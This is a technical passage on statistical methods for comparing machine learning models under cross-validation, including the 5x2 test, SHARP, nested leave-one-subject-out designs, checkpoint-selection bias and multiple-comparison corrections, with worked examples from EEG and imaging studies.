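Probabilities are easier than p-values to combine across data sets. Suppose the new condition is better with probability 0.96 on one data set, 0.80 on another and 0.70 on a third, and that the data sets are independent. It is then better on all three with probability 0.54, and on at least two with probability 0.92. In Corani and Benavoli's simulations, a test based on such counts controlled the false positive rate. The test had less power than a Wilcoxon test across data sets when each data set had one run of cross-validation, but generally more when each had ten runs.

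### The 5×2 cross-validated t-test

Dietterich designed a test in 1998 that measures the variation between training sets that do not overlap. It uses five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation.

1. Divide the subjects at random into halves $A$ and $B$.
2. Train under both conditions on $B$ and test on $A$, which gives an average difference $D_A$. Then swap the halves to get $D_B$.
3. Compute $S^2 = (D_A - D_B)^2/2$, which estimates the variance of such a difference from this one split.
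4. Do this for five random splits.
5. Divide $D_A$ from the first split by the square root of the average $S^2$, and compare the result with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the five splits of ten subjects give these differences in percentage points:

| Split | $D_A$ | $D_B$ | $S^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
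| 5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 8.0 |

The average $S^2$ is 4.1, so $t = 3.0/\sqrt{4.1} = 1.48$ and $p \approx 0.20$. If the researcher had happened to call the other half of the first split $A$, $t$ would be 0.49 and $p$ about 0.64. Nine of the ten differences affect only the denominator, and this wastes much of the test's power. A later variant, the 5×2 F-test, uses all ten in the numerator:

$$F = \frac{\sum (D_A^2 + D_B^2)}{2\sum S^2} = \frac{71.5}{41} = 1.74.$$

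The F statistic is below the 4.74 threshold for significance, so this test does not find a difference either, but its result no longer depends on how the researcher labels the halves.

As in any two-fold cross-validation, the two scores from a split are not completely independent, and the five splits reuse the same people, so the t distribution is only an approximation. Dietterich still found an acceptable false positive rate in his experiments, and he recommended the test for algorithms fast enough to run ten times.

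### SHARP

Zeng and colleagues proposed the SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated) test in 2026. Unlike the 5×2 test, it never trains a model on one half and tests it on the other.

1. Divide the subjects at random into halves $A$ and $B$, keeping all of a person's recordings in the same half.
2. Run a complete cross-validation under both conditions inside $A$, and average the differences to get $D_A$. Do the same inside $B$ to get $D_B$.
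3. Repeat this with $J$ random splits. Zeng and colleagues used 60 splits with five-fold cross-validation, or 30 with ten-fold.
4. Use the two sets of averages to estimate the variance $\sigma_h^2$ of one half's average and the correlation $\rho_h$ between averages from different splits.
5. Divide the overall mean $\bar D$ by its standard error and compare the result with the normal distribution.

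The variance in the last step is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \sigma_h^2\left(\frac{1}{2J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho_h\right).$$

The researcher can estimate both unknowns because $D_A$ and $D_B$ come from different people and are independent. Half of their average squared difference estimates $\sigma_h^2$. Across splits, the mean of $D_A$ and $D_B$ has an expected variance of $\sigma_h^2(\tfrac12 - \rho_h)$, so the observed variance of these means gives an estimate of $\rho_h$. If $\sigma_h^2$ is 4 and the means have a variance of 0.4, then $\rho_h$ is 0.4, and with many splits the standard error approaches $\sqrt{4\times0.4} = 1.26$ points.

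Using more splits makes the result depend less on any one division of the data, but the standard error doesn't approach zero because the term with $\rho_h$ remains. For the test, Zeng and colleagues estimate $\sigma_h^2$ and $\rho_h$ assuming that the true mean difference is zero. Of the versions they tried, this one controlled false positives best.

Halving the subjects means training on far fewer people:

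| Subjects in the study | Training subjects in ordinary LOSO | In the 5×2 test | In SHARP with LOSO in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 29 | 15 | 14 |

With ten subjects, SHARP tests whether the conditions differ when a model learns from four people. With twenty, the model learns from nine people, as in ordinary LOSO on ten. Dietterich states that applying such a result to the full data set requires assuming that the difference between the two procedures changes slowly with the size of the training set.

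A comparison between a simple classifier and a neural network can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the simple classifier wins by 2 points when both train on four subjects, but the network wins by 3 points when they train on nine. SHARP might then give a significant result in favor of the simple classifier, which would be correct for four training subjects but misleading for nine. A researcher can check for this by plotting the difference against the number of training subjects, though the plot cannot rule out a change beyond the largest training set.

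Small halves can also have too few people from one class. If five of ten people are patients, about one random split in five leaves one half with at most one patient. When LOSO holds out a half's only patient, the model has no patients to learn from. The researcher can prevent this by splitting patients and healthy people separately, so that one half gets two patients and the other three.

SHARP's use of the normal distribution in its last step is another concern when there are few subjects. In the simplest case, the choice of training subjects has no effect and each person's difference is the same in every split. With many splits, SHARP's standard error is then close to $s/\sqrt n$, as in the ordinary t-test. But SHARP compares the result with a cut-off of 1.96, while the t-test uses 2.26 for ten subjects to allow for the uncertainty in $s$. With normal, independent differences, SHARP's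 false positive rate would be about 8% for ten subjects and 6% for twenty. Zeng and colleagues tested samples of at least 100 cases, where the two cut-offs are almost equal.

If the seeds are fixed, covering every split of ten subjects into halves takes only 210 training runs per condition. There are 126 such splits, and each takes ten LOSO folds, which makes 1,260 folds. But each fold trains on four people, and there are 210 different groups of four, so folds with the same training group can share a model.

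### Nested cross-validation for intervals

Bates and colleagues use "nested cross-validation" to mean a procedure that measures how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the true error, although the term usually means tuning a model inside each training set. The procedure works as follows with $K$ folds.

1. Set one fold aside. Run cross-validation on the other $K-1$ folds and call the average error $\bar e_{\text{in}}$.
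2. Train a model on all $K-1$ folds, test it on the fold set aside, and call the average error $\bar e_{\text{out}}$.
3. Record the squared gap $a = (\bar e_{\text{in}} - \bar e_{\text{out}})^2$.
4. Record $b$, the variance of the individual errors in the fold set aside, divided by the number of cases in it.
5. Do this for every fold and for many random divisions into folds. Bates and colleagues used 200 divisions.
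6. Subtract the average $b$ from the average $a$ to estimate the mean squared error of cross-validation.

The subtraction corrects for noise in $\bar e_{\text{out}}$, which estimates the model's true error from a finite number of test cases. Given the model, this noise is independent of $\bar e_{\text{in}}$, so on average $a$ equals the squared error of cross-validation plus the variance of the noise, which $b$ estimates. Bates and colleagues then scale the result to the full sample size and use its square root as the standard error.

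In their simulation with 90 cases, the usual 90% intervals missed the expected test error about 30% of the time. The nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide and missed it about 14% of the time. In an experiment on real crime statistics with samples of 50 communities, the usual intervals missed the trained model's error 24% of the time. The nested intervals were 2.8 times as wide and still missed it 14% of the time. The method improves coverage in small samples but does not guarantee the stated coverage.

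With LOSO, the held-out fold contains only one subject, so step 4 has no variance to compute. The researcher would have to hold out at least two subjects at a time. With ten subjects in five pairs, the outer models train on eight subjects and the inner ones on six, so the training sets shrink much less than in SHARP. But each value of $b$ comes from only two subjects, and the difference between the averages of $a$ and $b$ can be very noisy or even negative.

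Bates and colleagues therefore keep the standard error between the ordinary one and $\sqrt K$ times that value. In the running example with five pairs, these limits are 0.97 and 2.16 points. The ratio of the mean gain to its standard error could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.79, so the method may leave the result largely unresolved for ten subjects.

The procedure in the paper estimates the error of one model. The argument for subtracting $b$ also holds if the differences between two conditions replace the errors, but Bates and colleagues anticipate this use without testing it. They report that the procedure takes about 1,000 times as many training runs as ordinary cross-validation. A study of ten people needs far fewer, because there are only 45 different groups of eight and 210 of six to train on.

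### How the tests compare in simulations

Zeng and colleagues compared SHARP with 12 other tests in the same 420 scenarios they used to measure the uncorrected t-test's error rates. To measure power, they shuffled labels in only one of the two copies of each data set, so that models trained on the other copy were better on average. They checked coverage against the average difference over all the samples in a scenario because they could not know the true difference exactly.

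| Test | False positives at the 0.05 cut-off | Power | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected t-test | about 19% on average with one ten-fold run | not comparable | well below 95% |
| Corrected t-test | clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds, and in 44% with ten | slightly below SHARP | 95% on average with five folds, but uneven |
| 5×2 t-test | controlled | 27.8 percentage points below SHARP | close to 100% |
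| SHARP | controlled in nearly all scenarios | highest | 96% |

The 27.8 points are a difference in how often the tests detected a real improvement, averaged over the scenarios and using the five-fold version of SHARP. The 5×2 F-test had more power than the 5×2 t-test but less than SHARP.

They also included the empirical test of differences, whose p-value is twice the share of differences with the less common sign. In the running example, two of the ten differences are negative, so the p-value would be 0.4. If a fifth of people truly get worse under the new condition, adding subjects will not make the result significant. The test controlled false positives but had the lowest power of the tests that allow for dependence.

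The corrected t-test's performance depended on how Zeng and colleagues simulated equal models. Under a second simulation scheme, it controlled false positives, its intervals had stable coverage, and its power was about the same as SHARP's. The other conclusions did not change. The correction assumes a fixed correlation for a given split, so it works when a scheme produces about that much correlation or less. SHARP estimates the correlation, so it can adapt to both schemes.

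The high false positive rates in the first scheme came from repeated cross-validation with 300 differences per study. With ten folds, the factor under the square root is $1/300 + 1/9 = 0.114$, compared with 0.211 for a single run, which makes the standard error about a quarter smaller. The repetitions make the mean somewhat more stable, but probably not by enough to justify that reduction. A single LOSO run uses the larger factor. If $\rho$ were 0.13, the uncorrected test with ten folds would have a false positive rate of 19%, and the corrected test on a single run would have a rate of about 7%.

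None of the scenarios used leave-one-out cross-validation, and none had fewer than 100 cases. Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP by default and the corrected t-test when halving the sample would leave too little data. For LOSO studies with 10 to 30 people, this advice favours the corrected test, which leaves the training sets intact and needs no extra runs. SHARP is more attractive when half the subjects are enough to train a model that behaves like the final one. A researcher who can run both could use the corrected test as the main analysis and SHARP to check whether the corrected test's assumed correlation is far too low.

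### What correction does to published results

Corrected p-values can be many orders of magnitude larger than uncorrected ones when a study repeats its cross-validation. Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) report both in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*. They predicted people's cognitive test scores from brain scans and compared ways of summarising the scans, measuring performance as the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The baseline used the correlations between the activity of different brain regions, and the new method compressed the signals before computing these correlations. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation 20 times, which gave 200 performance differences per comparison.

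| Data set and map of brain regions | Gain in correlation | Uncorrected p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOMIC, AAL | 0.065 | $1.7\times10^{-27}$ | 0.034 |
| AOMIC, Schaefer | 0.060 | $4.9\times10^{-24}$ | 0.034 |
| HCP, AAL | 0.038 | $6.6\times10^{-16}$ | 0.092 |
| HCP, Schaefer | 0.028 | $6.6\times10^{-11}$ | 0.153 |

The last column also includes an adjustment for multiple comparisons, but nearly all of the change in the bottom row comes from correcting for the correlation between folds. The mean gain there is 0.49 standard deviations of the differences. The uncorrected t statistic is $0.49\sqrt{200} = 6.9$. The corrected one is $0.49/\sqrt{1/200+1/9} = 1.44$, which gives $p \approx 0.15$ even before the adjustment for multiple comparisons. All ten such comparisons in the paper are significant without correction, and five remain significant with it.

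Marraffini and colleagues call the correction conservative and read their corrected values as upper bounds. The simulations by Zeng and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because the corrected test produced too many false positives most often under repeated ten-fold cross-validation. The two results at 0.034 are therefore less secure than they look. The gains are positive in all four rows, which is some further evidence for the new method, although each pair of rows uses the same people. Marraffini and colleagues estimate that the smallest of the four gains would need about 2,000 subjects, rather than 955, to be significant.

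An apparently large improvement can also fail to reach significance after correction. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) sorted images of cervical cells into five types. Averaging the predictions of two networks lowered three measures of unreliable predictions by 17%, 36% and 43% relative to the best single network. With the corrected t-test, no gain was significant on any of eight measures (adjusted p-values of 0.168 or more).

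If 0.168 is the smallest adjusted p-value, an uncorrected test would have supported a confident claim of improvement. The adjustment multiplies the smallest of the eight p-values by eight, so the unadjusted value would be 0.021. With 15 differences from five folds and three seeds, this corresponds to a corrected $t$ of about 2.6. The ordinary $t$ would be 2.18 times as large, or about 5.7, and its p-value would be around 0.0005 even after multiplication by eight.

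Albzour and Lam warn that their correction is incomplete, because the three seeds reuse the same five folds. Averaging over the seeds within each fold first would give five differences and a factor of $1/5+1/4 = 0.45$ instead of $1/15+1/4 = 0.32$. The critical value would rise from 2.14 to 2.78. Averaging would also remove some of the training noise, so the p-values might go up or down, but the test would no longer count repeated runs on the same images as new evidence.

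The size of the test set also matters, as Henderson and Fulcher (2026) unintentionally show in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*. They compared six software libraries for summarising time series on 124 classification problems, using 30 random splits per problem, the kind of design for which Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction. With the corrected test, 85.3% of the comparisons between libraries were ties. The remaining 14.7% is well above the 5% expected from chance alone, so some of the differences are probably real.

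Some of the ties may result from the correction. One problem's original split puts 99% of the data in the test set, so the correction assumes a correlation of 0.99 between splits and makes the standard error about 54 times as large as the ordinary one. A library would be declared better only if its average lead were more than 20 standard deviations of the differences. For a problem with about 82% of the data in the training set, the corrected standard error is only 2.8 times as large as the ordinary one. A tie on the first problem is therefore almost no evidence that the libraries perform equally well.

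## Separate subjects for choosing and for testing models

Premise 5 is that the researcher fixed the comparison before seeing the scores. A LOSO study can violate this premise during model selection, before anyone computes a p-value. If researchers use a held-out subject's score both to choose a model and to test it, the chosen model looks better than it is, because luck on that subject partly determined the choice.

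### How held-out subjects get used twice

The reuse often happens inside the training code. A neural network trains in repeated passes through the data, and researchers usually keep the saved version, or checkpoint, that does best on data outside the training set. If those data come from the held-out subject, researchers have picked the checkpoint that does best on the same person they test it on.

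Suppose a researcher tests ten equally good checkpoints on each subject and reports the best score. A subject's scores vary between checkpoints by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported scores are on average about 3.1 points too high. Adding subjects does not reduce this bias, because the researcher picks a favourable checkpoint for each one.

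Tuning a single setting, such as the learning rate, on the LOSO average does less harm. With the same noise and ten subjects, the averages for ten equally good settings have a standard deviation of only $2/\sqrt{10} = 0.63$ points, so the best average is about 1 point too high. This bias does shrink with more subjects.

Subtracting one condition's score from the other's removes the bias only if both conditions benefit from it equally. Researchers often tune their own method but run the old one with its published settings. Suppose they try ten variants of the new condition, none truly better than the old one, and the variants' mean gains vary independently with the running example's standard error of 0.97 points. On average, the best variant then appears 1.5 points better than the old condition, and in 22% of studies at least one variant shows a statistically significant gain.

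Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured such biases on 2,047 tabular data sets. Using the test data to decide when to stop training raised the AUC by 0.008 on average, and using the test data to pick the best of ten configurations raised it by 0.040. The second figure overstates the bias, because the baseline was a randomly chosen configuration and some configurations really are better. The gain from picking the best of ten random seeds is closer to pure luck. It was 0.137 in samples of 50 rows but only 0.005 in samples of 10,000.

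Part of the gain from choosing a checkpoint sometimes carries over to trials that weren't used to choose it. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, chose checkpoints on some of a person's trials and scored them on other trials from the same person. When they had 80 checkpoints to choose from instead of five, one network's accuracy rose by 6.2 points on the trials used for choosing and fell by 1.2 points on the others. When training and test trials came from different sessions, however, between 30% and 55% of the same network's gain carried over in three data sets. Users get this benefit only if they supply labelled trials from the new session, and the results don't show how well the chosen checkpoint would work on another person.

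### Nested LOSO

To tune a model without touching the test subject, a researcher can run a second LOSO inside each training set.

1. Set aside test subject $i$.
2. Hold out each of the other $n-1$ subjects in turn as a validation subject. Train with every candidate setting on the remaining $n-2$, and score the results on the validation subject.
3. Pick the setting with the best average validation score.
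4. Train on all $n-1$ subjects with that setting, and score subject $i$ once.
5. Do this for every subject, under both conditions.

Baygin and colleagues add that every step that learns from data, including rescaling and feature selection, must run again within each inner training set. The chosen setting may differ between test subjects, because nested LOSO evaluates the whole learning procedure, including tuning. With ten subjects and 20 candidate settings, nested LOSO takes $10\times(9\times20+1) = 1{,}810$ training runs per condition. If the researcher fixed every setting before seeing the data, nesting adds little.

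Nesting does not make the folds independent, so the t-test has the same problem as before.

### Plain and nested LOSO on the same EEG data

Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, measured how much reusing test subjects matters. They trained four networks on three tasks: distinguishing people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people; distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people; and recognising real or imagined movements of the left or right fist. They trained more than 100,000 models across the whole project, which also covered other ways of splitting the data.

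In plain LOSO, they deliberately followed the common practice of using the test subject to decide when to stop training, while in nested LOSO they used a different subject. Early stopping needs a validation subject in every run, so they skipped step 4 above and tested the inner models directly. This gave each test subject $n-1$ scores, one per validation subject, and they took the median.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) in percent, first under plain LOSO and then under nested LOSO. The nested figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Del Pup and colleagues report. The number in brackets is how many people scored higher under nested LOSO.

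| Network | Parkinson's (81 people) | Alzheimer's (88 people) | Fist movements (106 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99.4 → 88.4 (0) | 88.2 → 63.0 (4) | 59.0 → 53.6 (14) |
| EEGNet | 97.8 → 76.7 (2) | 94.4 → 59.9 (9) | 54.1 → 52.3 (39) |
| DeepConvNet | 100 → 81.7 (1) | 90.6 → 52.4 (6) | 58.9 → 52.4 (19) |
| T-ResNet | 91.4 → 70.2 (2) | 73.9 → 45.1 (7) | 48.9 → 46.0 (31) |

The reuse also changed which network scored higher. On the Parkinson's task, DeepConvNet beat the much smaller ShallowConvNet by 0.6 points under plain LOSO but lost to it by 6.7 points under nested LOSO. A paired test on the plain scores would therefore have compared both how good the networks were and how much each gained from the reuse.

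The drop was much larger in the two clinical tasks, probably because each person has only one label. During training, a network may favour "patient" at one point and "healthy" at another. Stopping based on a patient's own score selects a point when the network favours "patient". In the fist task, each person supplied every class, so favouring one class did not improve that person's score.

Del Pup and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone does not show which method is wrong. They added another level of nesting to versions with several subjects per fold, and this preliminary analysis indicated that the plain scores were too optimistic.

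A separate validation subject helps only if the researcher does not choose that subject based on the test results. In the clinical tasks, changing the validation subject sometimes moved a test subject's accuracy across almost the full 0–100% range. A researcher who picked the most favourable validation subject for each test subject could have reported a median accuracy of 99% for DeepConvNet on the Alzheimer's task.

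They ran no significance tests because overlapping training sets make the scores dependent and the scores are not normally distributed. They considered the corrected t-test, but it assumes normality and was designed to compare two classifiers under one cross-validation scheme, whereas they were comparing two schemes. On the Parkinson's task, at most two of 81 people scored higher under nesting, so a p-value would have added little to the description.

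For studies with up to 20 subjects, they recommend full nested LOSO, which takes at most 380 training runs per model. For 21 to 50 subjects, they suggest replacing the inner LOSO with ten-fold cross-validation, and for more than 50, using ten folds at both levels.

### Counting the comparisons

Nesting guards against bias from choices made during training, but not from choosing which results to report. Suppose a study has four models, three conditions and two scores, such as accuracy and F1. Three conditions form three pairs, so testing every pair for every model and score takes $4\times3\times2 = 24$ tests. If no condition differs from another and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is $1-0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$. Tests on the same subjects are not independent, which usually lowers that chance, but the average number of false positives is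 still 1.2.

The choice of score alone gives researchers considerable freedom. In Roth's experiments, switching scores changed the ranking of the models on 31% of the data sets.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With $m$ tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. At the first p-value above its cut-off, the procedure stops, and that result and all later ones count as non-significant. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, works through an example in which three tuned versions of a decision-tree program compete with the untuned one:

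| p-value | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | significant |
| 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | significant |
| 0.607 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | not significant |

The simpler Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.017 for all three hypotheses and would reject only the first. If the smallest p-value had been 0.018, Holm's procedure would have stopped at that test and rejected none of the hypotheses, including the one with a p-value of 0.019.

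The guarantee does not require independent tests. Suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first tests one of these, none of the $m_0$ has been rejected yet, so the cut-off is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of $m_0$ valid p-values falls below that cut-off is at most $m_0\times0.05/m_0 = 5\%$.

The p-values must be valid, and correlated folds inflate the false-positive rate more at strict cut-offs. With 24 tests, the first cut-off is 0.0021. For ten subjects and a between-fold correlation of 0.1, an uncorrected t-test gives a p-value below that cut-off by chance about 1.7% of the time, eight times the intended rate. At a cut-off of 0.05, the same correlation triples the false-positive rate.

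The running example's p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after correction for 24 comparisons. A sign-flip test on ten subjects could reach significance only if every subject changed in the same direction, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.0020. Naming one main comparison in advance mostly avoids this problem. Demšar makes a similar point about studies that test all 21 pairs of seven algorithms when the question is whether one new algorithm beats the other six.

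### Frozen models and new subjects

Testing the models on subjects whose data were not used to train or choose them removes both the correlation between folds and the reuse of test subjects.

1. Divide the subjects at random into a development group and a test group, or recruit the test group later.
2. Do all training and choosing in the development group.
3. Freeze one model per condition, along with the planned comparison.
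4. Score every test subject once under both conditions, and run the paired t-test on the differences.

Once the two models are fixed, each difference depends only on the person tested. Independent people therefore give independent differences, so $\rho$ is zero and $s^2/n$ estimates the right variance. The test still needs roughly normal differences or a fairly large test group. It supports a claim about these two models on people like those in the test group. LOSO cannot test that claim because it never scores the final models. Retraining on everyone later produces a new pair of models that nobody has tested. Baygin and colleagues likewise warn that if the test results lead to a change in the model, the test group has become development data.

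The p-value is much weaker evidence about the learning procedures. Suppose two architectures are equally good on average, but the true gap between a pair of trained models varies with the choice of development subjects, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With differences as spread out as in the running example, the t-test gives a significant result about 35% of the time with ten test subjects and 92% of the time with 1,000. Most of these results correctly identify the better of the two trained models, but it would always be a mistake to conclude from them that one architecture is better on average.

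Splitting also leaves little data for training and testing when there are few subjects. If ten subjects are split into two groups of five, the models train on five people instead of nine, and a t-test on the other five has little power. Zeng and colleagues agree that a single split makes paired tests valid, but they advise against it for small samples because the result can depend heavily on which subjects are in each group.

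*Enhancing EEG-Based Brain Pattern Recognition Through Functional-Network-Level Volume Conduction Mitigation* (2026) reduces this drawback by freezing only the settings. It tuned the method on five of its 15 subjects and evaluated it on the other ten, with a separate classification experiment for each of their 30 recordings. The stated reason for tuning on only five people is that the method has few parameters to tune. Each experiment used recordings from only one person, so the ten people's results are independent given the settings, but the 30 recordings still count as ten observations.

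*Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* (2026) repeats the split with three seeds to check how much the results depend on it. For each seed, it holds out a different 20% of subjects, develops three candidate models on the rest, and tests the one with the best validation score once on the held-out subjects. Within one split, the test subjects are independent given the model. The three evaluations are not independent of each other, although the paper says they are, because the subjects held out for one seed are in the development group for the other two. This links the three scores in the same way as scores from cross-validation folds.

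A team can use all its current subjects to develop its models if it then freezes the models and tests them on newly recruited volunteers.

### Cross-validation against a single split

Cross-validation makes better use of the data when the aim is to estimate how well a procedure performs, rather than to get a valid p-value. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, took small samples from very large data sets and repeatedly split each sample at random, holding out 20% for testing. They used the rest of each data set, such as 244,912 tissue images or 600,000 reviews, to find each trained model's error almost exactly.

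The reported "sample gain" is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to match the precision of cross-validation. After 200 splits of simulated data, it was about 5 for ridge regression, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that uses random features. On real data, it reached about 11 after 20 splits. Five splits can test every case once, but further splits test the same cases with differently trained models, which averages out mistakes peculiar to one training set.

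Cross-validation also ranked algorithms more reliably than a single split. With 80 training images, the better of two image networks came out ahead in 64% of 50 runs using a single split and in 96% using 20 splits. With 3,000 training reviews, the language model XLM-RoBERTa usually beat BERT on a single split but occasionally failed to learn, which made its average slightly worse than BERT's. A single split correctly ranked BERT higher in 24% of runs, and 20 splits did so in 56%. A test of two frozen models would normally miss such occasional failures, however many people it included.

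Ranking two models correctly is easier than showing that the difference between them is significant. Eve and colleagues applied the corrected t-test to single runs of 20 splits, in 14 comparisons where a real difference existed. The test never detected the difference in nine of them, and its power was never much above 30%. In one case, cross-validation ranked two networks correctly in all 50 runs, but the test was significant in only 10% of them. With 20% of the data in each test set, the average difference has to exceed about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the differences across splits to be significant, and adding more splits hardly lowers this threshold.

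These results suggest that LOSO is better than a single split for estimating a difference from 10 to 30 people. The size of the advantage may be different here, because one LOSO run tests each person only once and the experiments used separate images and reviews instead of people with many recordings. The sample gain also excludes variation in true error between trained models, so it does not measure all the uncertainty about expected test error.

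### Several data sets

A researcher with several data sets can treat each one as a single observation. Demšar recommends running cross-validation on each data set, averaging the scores under each condition, and applying the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences between these averages.

Correlated folds are not a problem here, because the test estimates uncertainty from the spread between data sets. Each data set has its own people and trained models, so that spread already includes the shift that all folds within one data set share. The data sets must be independent, so they cannot be several recordings of the same volunteers.

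Demšar's example compares the decision-tree program before and after tuning on 14 data sets. Tuning raised the AUC on ten, lowered it on two and made no difference on two. In the Wilcoxon test, the ranks against tuning add up to 12, and a sum of 21 or less is significant at the 0.05 level. He prefers this test to a t-test here because a gain of 2 points may mean something different on each data set, and because one extreme data set can dominate an average.

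The sample size is the number of data sets, however many people each contains. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six data sets, for the same reason that a sign-flip test requires six subjects. Zeng and colleagues recommend the test for more than five data sets and warn that it has low power with fewer than ten.

For two to five data sets, they advise running SHARP or the corrected t-test on each and checking whether the results agree. They call agreement informal evidence that one model would also win in other populations. The check should include which model did better even where the difference is not significant, because counting only significant wins can miss overwhelming evidence. Demšar gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that wins on all of 1,000 data sets, though the difference is not significant on any of them.

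A significant Wilcoxon result does not guarantee a consistent advantage. In the rankings Oh examined, leads on a language-model benchmark were about as fragile with 57 subject areas as with seven, because the models' relative strengths differed across areas. A conclusion drawn from the Wilcoxon result also applies only to populations like those in the data sets.
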